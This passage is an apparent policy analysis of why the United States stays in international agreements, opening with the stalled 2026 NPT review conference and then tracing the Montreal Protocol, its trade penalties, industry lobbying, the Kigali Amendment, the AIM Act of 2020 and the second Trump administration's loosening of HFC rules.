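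Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed assessment, and the treaty's obligations remain in force whether or not delegates agree on a text. But the failures damage the bargain of 1995, in which the non-nuclear states gave up their vote on renewal partly in exchange for stricter reviews. Those reviews have produced no agreed outcome since 2010.

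*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that review conferences should stop focusing on regional issues, because a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time. That would be hard to arrange, since a regional resolution helped make the treaty permanent. It also might not be enough, since Viet said that delegates had difficulties with more than one section of the draft, and *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found in November that divisions continued over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful nuclear energy.

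### What the United States says about staying

American presidents of both parties have publicly endorsed the treaty. Donald Trump marked its fiftieth anniversary in March 2020 with a supportive statement. In January 2022 Joe Biden joined the leaders of the other four nuclear-weapon states in declaring that they remained committed to their NPT obligations, including Article VI. A provision of US law, reprinted in *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, "strongly urges" countries outside the treaty to join it.

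In Trump's second term, the US delegation to the 2026 conference in New York used the treaty mainly as a standard to hold Iran to. That gives the administration a reason to stay, because a country outside the NPT would have trouble demanding that others obey it. The conference also fits the explanation based on the treaty's imbalance, since the United States pressed hardest for the obligations that bind other countries.

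The United States benefits from the treaty because more than 180 other countries forgo nuclear weapons, but any of them can withdraw on three months' notice. Iranian legislators began drafting a withdrawal bill in June 2025. Japan and South Korea have the industry to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly if they lose faith in American protection. If several countries withdrew, the United States could remain a member in good legal standing but benefit little from the treaty.

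## The Montreal Protocol since 1987

The Montreal Protocol required American companies to stop making chemicals they sold worldwide. In the mid-1970s, the United States used nearly half the global supply. US support for the protocol therefore needs a different explanation from its support for the Nonproliferation Treaty, which mostly restrains other countries.

Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants because the alternatives were flammable or toxic, and later used them as propellants in aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs rise slowly into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. A chlorine atom can break up one ozone molecule after another, so a little chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone. The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites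 a 1971 estimate that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year. Some CFCs last a century or more, so a government that waited for proof of harm could not quickly undo the harm.

### How the protocol works

The 1987 text obliged developed countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then cut it to half the 1986 level by 1998. It also froze their use of three halons (fire-extinguishing chemicals) from 1992. Members later replaced these limits with complete phase-outs and added more substances. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) has a separate article for each newer family of chemicals. The table gives the main end dates, though members allow some exemptions.

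| Chemicals | Main use | Phase-out in developed countries | Phase-out in developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | Cooling, aerosols, foam | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl bromide | Killing pests in soil and stored crops | 2005 | 2015 |
| Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) | Temporary substitutes for CFCs | 2020 | 2030 |

Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment". If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limit binds every member about six months later without ratification, including those that voted against it. In 1992 members used an adjustment to bring the end of CFC production in developed countries forward from 2000 to 1996. In 2007, with strong support from George W. Bush's administration, they sped up the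 phase-out of HCFCs by ten years.

Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But when the Senate consented to the protocol in 1988, it accepted the adjustment procedure and thereby approved future limits made under it. As a result, opponents have had few later votes in which to defeat the treaty.

The protocol gives developing countries more time to make cuts. The original text let a developing country delay its cuts if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year (reprinted in English in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). India and China considered this inadequate, pointing out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90% of its CFCs.

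In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching from chemicals the protocol controls. A refrigerator factory can claim for new equipment, but not for expenses it would have had anyway. A committee with equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries decides how to spend the money. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new contributions, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the protocol.

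### Why leaving would hurt exporters

A member can leave the protocol on one year's notice after four years under the first CFC limits. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out what the other members would have to do if the United States left to free its chemical companies from the limits.

If the United States left the protocol, the remaining members would have to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from it, so American producers would lose their foreign customers to competitors in those countries. Members would also have to ban exports of the chemicals to the United States, so American factories that bought them abroad would lose their suppliers. Members could not offer new subsidies, credit or insurance for exports of equipment that would help Americans produce the chemicals. They also agreed to ban imports from nonmembers of listed products that contain CFCs or halons. American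 producers would be left with the home market, where a US statute would still forbid most of what they had hoped to sell.

If the United States left the protocol but kept obeying its limits, Article 4 would allow members to trade with it only if a meeting of the members found it in full compliance. The United States would then have the same obligations as before but no vote on new limits. Staying in the protocol and rejecting an amendment would not avoid the trade restrictions either, because members treat a country as a non-member for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted.

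The 1987 version was milder on exports but also encouraged countries to join. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, according to the text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR. If a country made 100 tonnes, imported none and exported 30, its consumption would be 70 tonnes if the buyer's country belonged to the protocol and 100 if it did not. Its exporters therefore had a reason to want their customers' governments to join.

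The protocol's trade penalties are more effective when more countries belong. A country outside a small group could still trade with other non-members, but every country has now ratified the protocol. The penalties also work only if a country has trade to lose. International trade in new CFCs has almost ended, so a threat to ban it would no longer deter anyone, and most of the remaining pressure comes from the threat to trade in newer chemicals such as HFCs.

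### The fight inside the Reagan administration

Americans had begun to give up CFCs long before the treaty. After news of Rowland and Molina's theory spread, consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants in nonessential products, and production of these sprays fell by nearly 95%. The ban cost little because spray cans were easy to replace or do without. European governments thought the science too speculative to justify a similar ban, and Europe overtook the United States as the largest source of CFC emissions.

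Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 brought in officials who were sceptical of new environmental rules. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks said that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have banned aerosols. The American position changed in 1983, after William Ruckelshaus took over the EPA, but the United States asked other countries only to copy its aerosol ban, which would cost Americans nothing.

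In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. The discovery of this "hole" strengthened the officials who wanted much deeper cuts in CFCs, and by the end of 1986 American negotiators were proposing a 95% reduction. In early 1987 the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews the cost of regulations, led opposition to this proposal within the administration. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and sun cream. The remark leaked to the press, and environmental groups ridiculed it.

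The Senate voted 80-2 to urge Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a cut of at least half and eventually the virtual elimination of the chemicals. The president's Council of Economic Advisers then found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, using either the industry's cost estimate or the EPA's. Sunstein quotes an American participant in the negotiations who called this study a "major break" in the argument. Reagan sided with the EPA. The 50% cut agreed at Montreal that September was a compromise between the American proposal and the freeze that Europe preferred. The Senate consented unanimously on 14 March 1988, and Reagan signed the instrument of ratification three weeks later.

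### What the government expected to gain

The EPA estimated the costs and benefits for the United States alone. Its projections ran to 2165, and the money is in 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Protocol takes effect worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
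| Net benefits | – | $1,352 billion | $3,554 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States should have cut its CFCs even if no other country did. But acting alone would only have delayed the damage, because growing use elsewhere would have destroyed almost as much ozone by 2100. Getting the rest of the world to join was worth another $2.2 trillion to Americans, at no extra cost to them.

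Most of the benefits came from avoiding cancers, many of them more than a century away. The EPA expected over five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50% cut. The value of such distant gains depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce a benefit for each year of delay. The government chose a low rate, which made the protocol look better. Sunstein also acknowledges that the EPA may have had an interest in a favourable result. Even so, the costs of acting alone would have exceeded the benefits only if the estimate of those benefits was about 65 times too high.

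Sunstein's later estimate, which builds on a 1997 Canadian study, is much smaller but still puts the protocol's net global benefit at roughly $900 billion between 1987 and 2060. It includes about 333,500 avoided skin cancer deaths, fewer than in the EPA's projection, partly because it stops a century earlier.

Sunstein concludes that the United States supported the protocol because Americans expected to gain far more than they paid. This explains why an administration that disliked regulation promoted the treaty, and why no strong opposition formed in either party. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, criticises reliance on cost-benefit analysis. One difficulty is that an estimate of national costs and benefits has no influence until somebody acts on it. The Council of Economic Advisers' study influenced the argument inside the White House in 1987, but a net national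 benefit does not guarantee that the companies facing the costs will cooperate.

### Did industry lead, follow or profit?

The main evidence in this dispute is the conduct of DuPont, then the world's largest CFC producer. In the 1970s one of its executives told senators that the ozone theory was "purely speculative", and the company lobbied against wider controls. It cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it publicly supported an international limit on CFC emissions.

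DuPont still resisted a phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The day after the Senate approved the protocol, a panel that NASA had organised reported that ozone was declining over much of the world and that CFCs were the primary cause of the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

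European officials suspected the Americans had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity in regulation. CFCs were cheap, earned modest profits and made up only about 2% of the company's sales. The substitutes were harder to make and would sell for several times the price, but customers would not buy them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont also warned that a phase-out had to include as many countries as possible, or production would move to those outside it.

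The timing is evidence against a secret plan. If DuPont had had substitutes ready in 1986, it would have gained from deep cuts in CFCs, but it opposed them for another 18 months. It also had reason to fear US regulation more than a treaty, which would at least bind its foreign competitors. Environmentalists had sued the EPA to force new rules, and senators had introduced bills to cut CFCs whether or not other countries did. The company appears to have responded to the science and the threat of regulation, and then worked out how to profit.

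The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found a similar pattern in other environmental disputes. In *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000), she argued that the United States tries to spread its environmental rules abroad when environmentalists want wider protection and American companies want their competitors to face the same costs. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), accepted that the American gains were large but put more weight on the treaty's design. Its trade restrictions stopped production from moving to countries without limits, and each new member gave countries outside the treaty another reason to join.

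All three accounts fit the events of 1987, but they differ in how well they explain what followed. The benefits Sunstein describes explain why the United States joined, but they are a weaker reason to stay now that most of the work is done, since Americans would still benefit from other countries' restraint if the United States left. The companies DeSombre describes would still object to losing rules that bind their competitors, and the trade restrictions Barrett describes would still apply.

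In 1995, after Republicans had won both houses of Congress, Tom DeLay, the third-ranking Republican in the House, and John Doolittle of California introduced bills to repeal or delay the CFC phase-out. But producers had already spent heavily on substitutes, their trade association opposed reopening the schedule, and the bills failed. Written for a free-market audience, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Doomsday Déjà vu* later made a case similar to DeLay and Doolittle's, calling the protocol a "cautionary tale" whose supporters had exaggerated the danger and understated the cost.

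### Title VI of the Clean Air Act

Those bills would have changed Title VI of the Clean Air Act, which implements the protocol in US law. Congress added it in 1990, and George H. W. Bush signed it that November. Title VI divides the chemicals into two classes. Class I contains the most damaging ones, including CFCs and halons, and the law originally required production of most of them to end by 2000. Class II contains the HCFCs, whose production must end by 2030.

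The EPA enforces the limits by giving each company tradable allowances to produce or import a certain quantity, and it lowers the total over time. Title VI also forbids technicians from deliberately releasing refrigerants into the air, requires warning labels on some products, and has the EPA decide which substitutes are safe enough to use. Repair shops, chemical makers and equipment manufacturers have built their businesses around these rules.

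If the protocol's members adopt an earlier phase-out date, the statute requires the EPA to speed up the American schedule. Where the statute and the protocol conflict, the stricter rule applies. The EPA can also speed up the schedule before other members act. In February 1992, days after the Senate voted 96-0 for faster action, Bush announced that the United States would stop producing CFCs by the end of 1995. The other members adopted nearly the same date that November.

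Like other implementing statutes, Title VI would remain in force if a president withdrew from the protocol. American companies would then face trade restrictions abroad with little relief from regulation at home.

### Bush and the Multilateral Fund

In the spring of 1990, a few months before Bush signed Title VI, his administration opposed creating the Multilateral Fund. The American share would be about a quarter, or some $40 million over the first three years, far less than the EPA's estimate of the benefits. The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, and the budget director, Richard Darman, worried more that the fund would set a precedent for payments on climate change, which could be enormous. The administration proposed that poorer countries rely on existing World Bank money.

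Allied governments, members of Congress and American chemical companies objected. The companies wanted India and China to join the protocol so that both countries would become customers for substitutes and could not undersell American producers with CFCs. Bush gave way in June, shortly before the London meeting that created the fund. The United States obtained a sentence stating that the arrangement did not prejudge how countries would handle other environmental problems.

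Bush never threatened to leave the protocol, and the resistance lasted only weeks. But the fund, like the IAEA's inspections, is a weak point in American performance because it depends on continued payments. Title VI requires companies to follow the phase-outs, but it does not require the government to pay for other countries to do the same.

### The exemptions for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide strained the commitment for longer. Farmers inject it into soil to kill pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops, and some of it escapes and destroys ozone. Members added it to the protocol in 1992. The EPA listed it as a Class I chemical, which under Title VI would have required production to end in 2001, four years before the date members later set for developed countries.

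Growers in California and Florida complained that they had no good substitute for methyl bromide and that their competitors in Mexico could use it until 2015. In 1998 Congress passed, and Bill Clinton signed, a law that delayed the American phase-out until 2005 and told the EPA not to go faster than the protocol required. The episode shows a limit of relying on an implementing statute, which Congress can also loosen.

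The protocol also allows members to approve continued production for "critical uses" that have no practical substitute. In 2003 George W. Bush's administration asked to keep using methyl bromide in 2005 at 39% of the 1991 level. The limit was already 30%, so the exemption from the phase-out would have let use rise. Other governments objected, and the meeting in Nairobi that autumn ended without agreement. At a special meeting in March 2004, members let the United States use 35%, with new production capped at 30% and the rest coming from existing stocks.

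The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA, arguing that the agency's rule allowed more production than the members' decision did. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case. It held that decisions members take after ratification, including the terms of the exemptions, are political commitments that American courts cannot enforce unless Congress makes them law. Courts could still enforce Title VI's instructions to the EPA.

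The Bush administration still supported parts of the protocol, ratifying two further amendments in 2003, the same year it sought the exemptions. Its position differed from the earlier US position on CFCs largely because the industries were different. DuPont could sell its customers a more expensive replacement, but a strawberry grower faced higher costs and gained nothing to sell. The United States pressed other countries to move faster on chemicals its companies could replace, but asked for more time when its farmers had no substitute.

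The United States stayed within the rules because members approved its requests for critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide. Those requests shrank almost every year as growers adopted other methods, and the last exemption covered 2016. Shippers can still use methyl bromide to kill pests in traded goods because the protocol has always exempted that use from the phase-out.

### The recovery of the ozone layer

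Members have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because the old chemicals take decades to leave the atmosphere. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if countries keep their current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

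The size of the ozone hole over Antarctica still varies with the weather. NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, announced on 4 November that the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The agency's scientists attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the continent, which kept the air there cold enough for chlorine to destroy ozone. They still expected recovery later this century, and a NASA veteran estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

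Recovery could come later than the 2022 dates. The protocol's limits do not cover chemicals that factories use up as ingredients for other products, on the assumption that little escapes. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that such industrial sources can be ignored. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that emissions from these ingredients, together with spacecraft debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

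## The Kigali Amendment and the 2020 law behind it

The Kigali Amendment limits HFCs, which many manufacturers adopted to replace CFCs and HCFCs as those were phased out. HFCs can trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016, world HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Without new limits, emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050. The secretariat expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

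### What the amendment requires

HFCs were the first chemicals on the protocol's list that do not themselves destroy ozone. Each member must cut its production and consumption of HFCs in steps, measured against its use in an earlier period.

| Countries | First limit | Later cuts | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries, including the United States | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
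| Most developing countries, including China | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, the Gulf states and a few others | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

The starting point for rich countries is based mainly on their HFC use in 2011–2013, while China's is based mainly on 2020–2022, when Chinese use was much higher. China therefore received a more generous starting point as well as more time, which later caused trouble in the US Senate.

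Members count HFCs by their warming effect, not their weight. The amendment assigns a value of 1,430 to HFC-134a, long the standard refrigerant in car air conditioners, and 675 to HFC-32, which many newer home units use. A company with 1,430 units left under its limit could sell one tonne of HFC-134a or about two tonnes of HFC-32. The amendment does not list propane, carbon dioxide or the newer synthetic refrigerants called HFOs, so a company that switches to them uses none of its limit.

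From 2033, members must also stop trading HFCs with countries that have not accepted the amendment, which extends the protocol's older trade restrictions to HFCs. By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified it. They include China and India (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, *10 Years After Kigali*, 2026), so a country outside the amendment would be unable to trade HFCs with nearly all the world's large markets.

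### Why ratification stalled

The United States had proposed HFC limits jointly with Canada and Mexico for years before the other members agreed. The members adopted the amendment on 15 October 2016, less than four weeks before Donald Trump was first elected president. Trump neither sent it to the Senate nor rejected it. In November 2017 a State Department official told the other members that the administration supported the amendment's goals. In June 2018 thirteen Republican senators wrote to Trump asking him to submit it.

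A court ruling had meanwhile made ratification less useful. In 2015 and 2016 Barack Obama's EPA restricted HFCs under its Title VI power to approve substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The HFC manufacturers Mexichem and Arkema sued. In August 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the agency could make companies replace ozone-depleting chemicals, but not HFCs they had already adopted. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in October 2018, according to Harvard EELP's *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*.

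If the Senate had approved the amendment at that point, the United States would have promised cuts that its government had no clear power to enforce. Supporters of HFC limits needed a new law whether or not the Senate approved the amendment. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The United States Finally Joins a Global Climate Treaty* describes how the group, which had defended the EPA's rules in court, changed its strategy after these setbacks.

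Thirteen states adopted their own HFC laws between 2018 and 2020 without waiting for Congress, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (Rabe, 2026). A company that sold air conditioners nationwide then had to follow several sets of rules, which gave it a reason to prefer a single federal law.

### What manufacturers expected to gain

As with CFCs, the companies that pressed for limits had replacements to sell. Honeywell and Chemours, the chemical company that DuPont spun off in 2015, held patents on HFOs and had joined the court case on the EPA's side. Ordinary HFCs had become cheap commodities, many of them made in Chinese factories. Equipment manufacturers such as Carrier, Trane and Lennox mainly wanted one predictable timetable for redesigning their products.

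Three business groups did much of the lobbying. The Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI) represents equipment manufacturers, and the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy represents both chemical and equipment companies. The US Chamber of Commerce brought in a wider range of businesses. *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (Schonhardt, 2025) quotes Chuck Chaitovitz, the Chamber's vice president for environmental affairs, as saying the argument was that the transition would "open up access to markets".

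Their most widely quoted numbers came from *Economic Impacts of U.S. Ratification of the Kigali Amendment*, a 2018 study by JMS Consulting and Inforum, an economic modelling group at the University of Maryland. It predicted that by 2027 ratification would add 33,000 manufacturing jobs, raise exports by about $5 billion a year and reduce imports by nearly $7 billion, compared with staying out. AHRI and the Alliance, which represented companies that hoped to benefit from ratification, commissioned the study.

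The predicted gains could still be right, but they depend heavily on what would have happened without ratification. Other countries were going to phase down HFCs with or without the United States, and American companies could have sold them new refrigerants for years even if the United States had stayed outside the amendment. The predictions therefore assume that, without ratification, American companies would have fallen behind because they lacked a home market or because of the trade ban. Supporters still cited the 33,000 jobs in 2022, but Congress had by then created the home market through domestic law, so ratification could add only part of the gain.

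The case for access to foreign markets does not depend on the study's exact figures. Rabe cites a projection that the world will have 9.5 billion cooling appliances by 2050, up from 3.6 billion in 2020. Most of the growth will be in developing countries. An American company shut out of trade with them in 2033 would lose sales just as their demand was rising fast.

The EPA's own estimate was larger. It expected the phase-down to produce a net gain of $284 billion between 2022 and 2050, Courthouse News reported. Most of that was the value of avoided climate damage around the world, though the agency also expected industry to save money.

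### How the AIM Act became law

The sponsors of the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act had obvious local interests. John Kennedy, a Republican, represents Louisiana, where Honeywell then made refrigerants, and Tom Carper, a Democrat, represented Delaware, where Chemours has its headquarters. Many other states also have factories that make coolants and cooling equipment. Both Rabe and Chemnick (2026), in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*, link this geography to the law's support in both parties.

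John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Republican who chaired the Senate's environment committee, held up the bill because it would have let states impose stricter rules. In September 2020 he reached a compromise with Kennedy and Carper. It barred new state rules on certain uses of HFCs for at least five years and gave some buyers, including the armed forces and manufacturers of asthma inhalers and semiconductors, priority access to the remaining supply.

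Congress then put the act into a year-end package of more than 5,000 pages that funded the government and pandemic relief. Trump signed the package on 27 December 2020, after complaining about other parts of it. His signature and the lopsided votes for the package are weak evidence of support for HFC limits, because rejecting the limits would have meant rejecting everything else. The months of bargaining over the bill are better evidence, because Barrasso could have kept it out of the package but settled for changes.

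The act sets national limits that match the amendment's, except that the initial 10% cut began in 2022. The EPA enforces the limits with tradable allowances, as it does under Title VI. The agency can also ban HFCs in particular types of new equipment and require companies to repair leaks and recover used refrigerant. Congress wrote the national limits into the statute but largely let the EPA set the deadlines for each type of equipment.

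### The Senate vote of September 2022

A week after taking office, Joe Biden ordered the State Department to prepare the amendment for the Senate within 60 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydrofluorocarbon Phasedown* (2021). The administration did not submit it until November 2021. The Senate consented to ratification by 69 votes to 27 on 21 September 2022. All 48 Democrats and allied independents who voted were in favour. Republicans split, with 21 in favour and 27 against, and four senators did not vote.

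With 96 senators voting, the amendment needed 64 votes, including at least 16 from Republicans, and it received 69. Support was much weaker than for the Montreal Protocol, which the Senate approved unanimously in 1988. The amendment is the only one of the five commitments that most Republican senators opposed at the start.

Barrasso led the opposition and focused on China, the world's largest producer of HFCs. He objected that the amendment treated China as a developing country, which gave it nine more years to reach its final cut and made it eligible for money from the Multilateral Fund. Republicans Dan Sullivan of Alaska and Mike Lee of Utah proposed a declaration that China is not a developing country and a condition that the secretary of state formally propose removing it from the protocol's list of such countries. The Senate adopted their proposal 96-0.

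The condition required the administration to propose reclassifying China, but did not make ratification depend on the result. The other members would have to agree to the change, and they have not done so. The condition let senators who supported the amendment register a complaint about China without putting ratification at risk. Rejecting the amendment would not have shortened China's deadlines, since China had already ratified on those terms.

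Free-market groups, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute, put more weight on cost. They argued that the new refrigerants and the equipment that uses them were more expensive, that a few patent holders would collect the difference, and that customers would choose better products without a law. Air conditioners have since become considerably more expensive. Rabe accepts that HFC limits probably contributed, but also blames tariffs on steel and aluminium, shortages of chips and skilled workers, and demand for larger and more sophisticated units. He adds that critics tend to ignore how more efficient equipment lowers electricity bills.

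These arguments about cost applied mainly to the AIM Act, which senators were not voting on. Opponents could still object that joining a treaty would make the act harder to repeal, and they were probably right.

### What passing the law first achieved

By 2022 the EPA had already issued the main rule, and companies had been subject to the 10% cut since January. The Senate was therefore not committing the country to unknown rules, which is the usual worry about an environmental treaty. Rejecting the amendment would have left the limits on HFCs in place for American companies and exposed exporters to the trade ban.

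It is hard to say how many votes this changed. If every Democrat and allied independent had supported the amendment in June 2018, along with the thirteen Republicans who wrote to Trump, it would have had 62 votes, five short of two-thirds of the full Senate. Other Republicans might have voted for it without signing the letter, but the count is consistent with the statute having won support the treaty would otherwise have lacked.

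Because Congress passed the AIM Act before the United States joined the amendment, a later president also had less to gain by leaving from the start. The act would stay in force after a withdrawal, so companies would lose customers abroad and still face the limits at home. Title VI would also outlast a withdrawal from the Montreal Protocol, but Congress added it two years after the Senate consented to that treaty.

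This approach works only if Congress is willing to legislate before the United States has a binding international obligation. The companies' lobbying, the state laws and a convenient spending bill made that possible in 2020. The statute also protects only the provisions written into it, and it largely left out the equipment deadlines and payments to other countries.

### The second Trump administration

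Trump strongly disliked climate agreements when he returned to office in January 2025, but when he withdrew from many international agreements at once a year later, he kept the US in the Kigali Amendment. Business opposition to leaving probably helps explain why. Before the administration had finished reviewing its treaties, Schonhardt reported that it was unlikely to withdraw from the Montreal Protocol, partly because doing so could hurt American companies.

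Republicans in Congress repealed many of the climate provisions in Biden's 2022 Inflation Reduction Act but made no formal attempt to repeal the AIM Act, according to Rabe. A resolution to cancel some of the EPA's HFC rules did not pass. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the legal basis for much American climate regulation. The AIM Act does not depend on that finding, because it separately instructs the EPA to limit HFCs.

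The administration used its discretion under the act to loosen the rules. In October 2025 the EPA proposed looser requirements for several types of equipment, and on 21 May 2026 Trump announced the final rule at the White House alongside grocery executives. Supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses had faced deadlines in 2026 and 2027 to stop replacing old systems with new HFC ones. The rule gave them five or six more years. Days later the agency proposed to exempt refrigerated trucks and shipping containers from rules on repairing leaks.

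The EPA expected the delay to save $976 million by 2050. Chemnick reports that the agency fully counted only the lower purchase price of older HFC systems and did not estimate the losses to American manufacturers that had prepared to sell alternatives. The Biden deadlines did not prevent shops from repairing equipment they already owned.

Manufacturers objected. HillPhoenix, which makes grocery refrigeration systems that use carbon dioxide, had tripled its workforce at a factory in Georgia and hired in Virginia and Iowa to meet the original deadlines. Lennox told the EPA that it had spent millions of dollars on materials for orders that customers would cancel. Solstice Advanced Materials, which Honeywell spun off in 2025, asked for shorter extensions. John Hurst, who runs the Alliance, complained that the rule would let foreign companies keep selling "their old legacy equipment", and some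 American manufacturers expected Chinese competitors to benefit most.

Industry support thus failed to protect the equipment deadlines, even under a president who had promised to revive American manufacturing. Grocery chains, which also employ people in every state, opposed the manufacturers and could promise lower food prices. A company that had bought machinery to make the new equipment had more at stake than a shop that would save money on a freezer, but the administration decided that food prices mattered more.

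In July, nineteen attorneys general and the Natural Resources Defense Council filed lawsuits challenging the rule, claiming that the delay would harm the environment and raise grocery prices, according to Gray's *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback* (2026). McKenna reported in November, in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (2026), that Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer that Vice President JD Vance visited in 2025, also sued because it thinks the EPA did not loosen the rules enough.

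Besides suing, states can pass their own laws now that the AIM Act's five-year restriction on new state rules has ended, in January 2026. Rabe expects many states to do so if Washington weakens the federal law significantly. National manufacturers would then face the same patchwork of state rules that had led them to seek a federal law.

In a separate case that threatened the act itself, the coolant company Choice Refrigerants argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed its lawmaking power to the EPA by letting the agency decide which companies receive allowances. An appeals court rejected this argument, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026, according to *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power* (Kurt, 2026). The EPA keeps its powers, but the justices could still take up the same question in another case. If Choice had won, the United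 States would still have been obligated to other countries to make the cuts but might have had no working system for making them.

### The phase-down schedule

The May rule did not change the national limits. The United States must still hold HFC production and consumption 40% below the starting level through 2028. The EPA's allowance rule, which a federal appeals court upheld in August 2025, remains in force. The United States has therefore kept in place the law required for its central obligation under the amendment.

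The delay lets supermarkets install more equipment that will need HFCs for decades, while the total supply keeps shrinking. HillPhoenix warned that prolonged demand for these refrigerants would raise prices for retailers and consumers. As long as the limits hold, the rule may mainly make HFCs more expensive and have less effect on how much companies produce. The larger risk to the climate is that Congress could loosen the schedule, since every shop that buys an HFC system gains a reason to ask for that.

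The next big cut will test this in 2029, when the limit falls from 60% of the starting level to 30%. The EPA's present rule sets allowances only through 2028. The act requires the agency to determine each year's allowances by the previous 1 October, so Trump's officials should issue those for 2029 about five weeks before the next presidential election. If they issued none, companies could not legally produce or import HFCs, since the act forbids both without allowances. But the agency could weaken the limits by enforcing them poorly. Rabe reports that it has already scaled back its work against smuggling at the border after deep cuts to its staff and budget.

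### Payments and the November 2026 meeting

The United States has stopped paying into the Multilateral Fund, after providing about a quarter of the fund's money since 1991. In mid-2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel funding for the protocol as part of a $437 million cut to international organisations, and Rabe wrote in April 2026 that Congress had halted the contributions. Neither the AIM Act nor Title VI requires these payments.

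American delegates have continued to take part in the protocol's meetings. In November 2025 they added an item on the protocol's "optimization" to the agenda, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). According to its *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), at talks in Bangkok they called an expert panel's scenarios for developing countries' funding needs in 2027–2029 "maximalist" and argued that earlier funding had far exceeded needs. Canada, Japan and the European Union also wanted estimates based on actual consumption.

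The panel's revised estimate was between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on only $695 million, down from nearly $1 billion in the previous package, and almost half of it was unspent money from earlier years. Members have traditionally decided by consensus, so the United States could have held up the agreement, but it did not. Members also approved savings of the kind Washington had been asking for, including a trial of shorter meetings, the Ozone Secretariat reports.

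Letting the package through does not oblige Congress to pay for it. If the United States resumed paying its traditional share, it would owe about a quarter of the $360 million in new contributions, or $90 million over three years. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January could approve that, although Trump could veto the bill.

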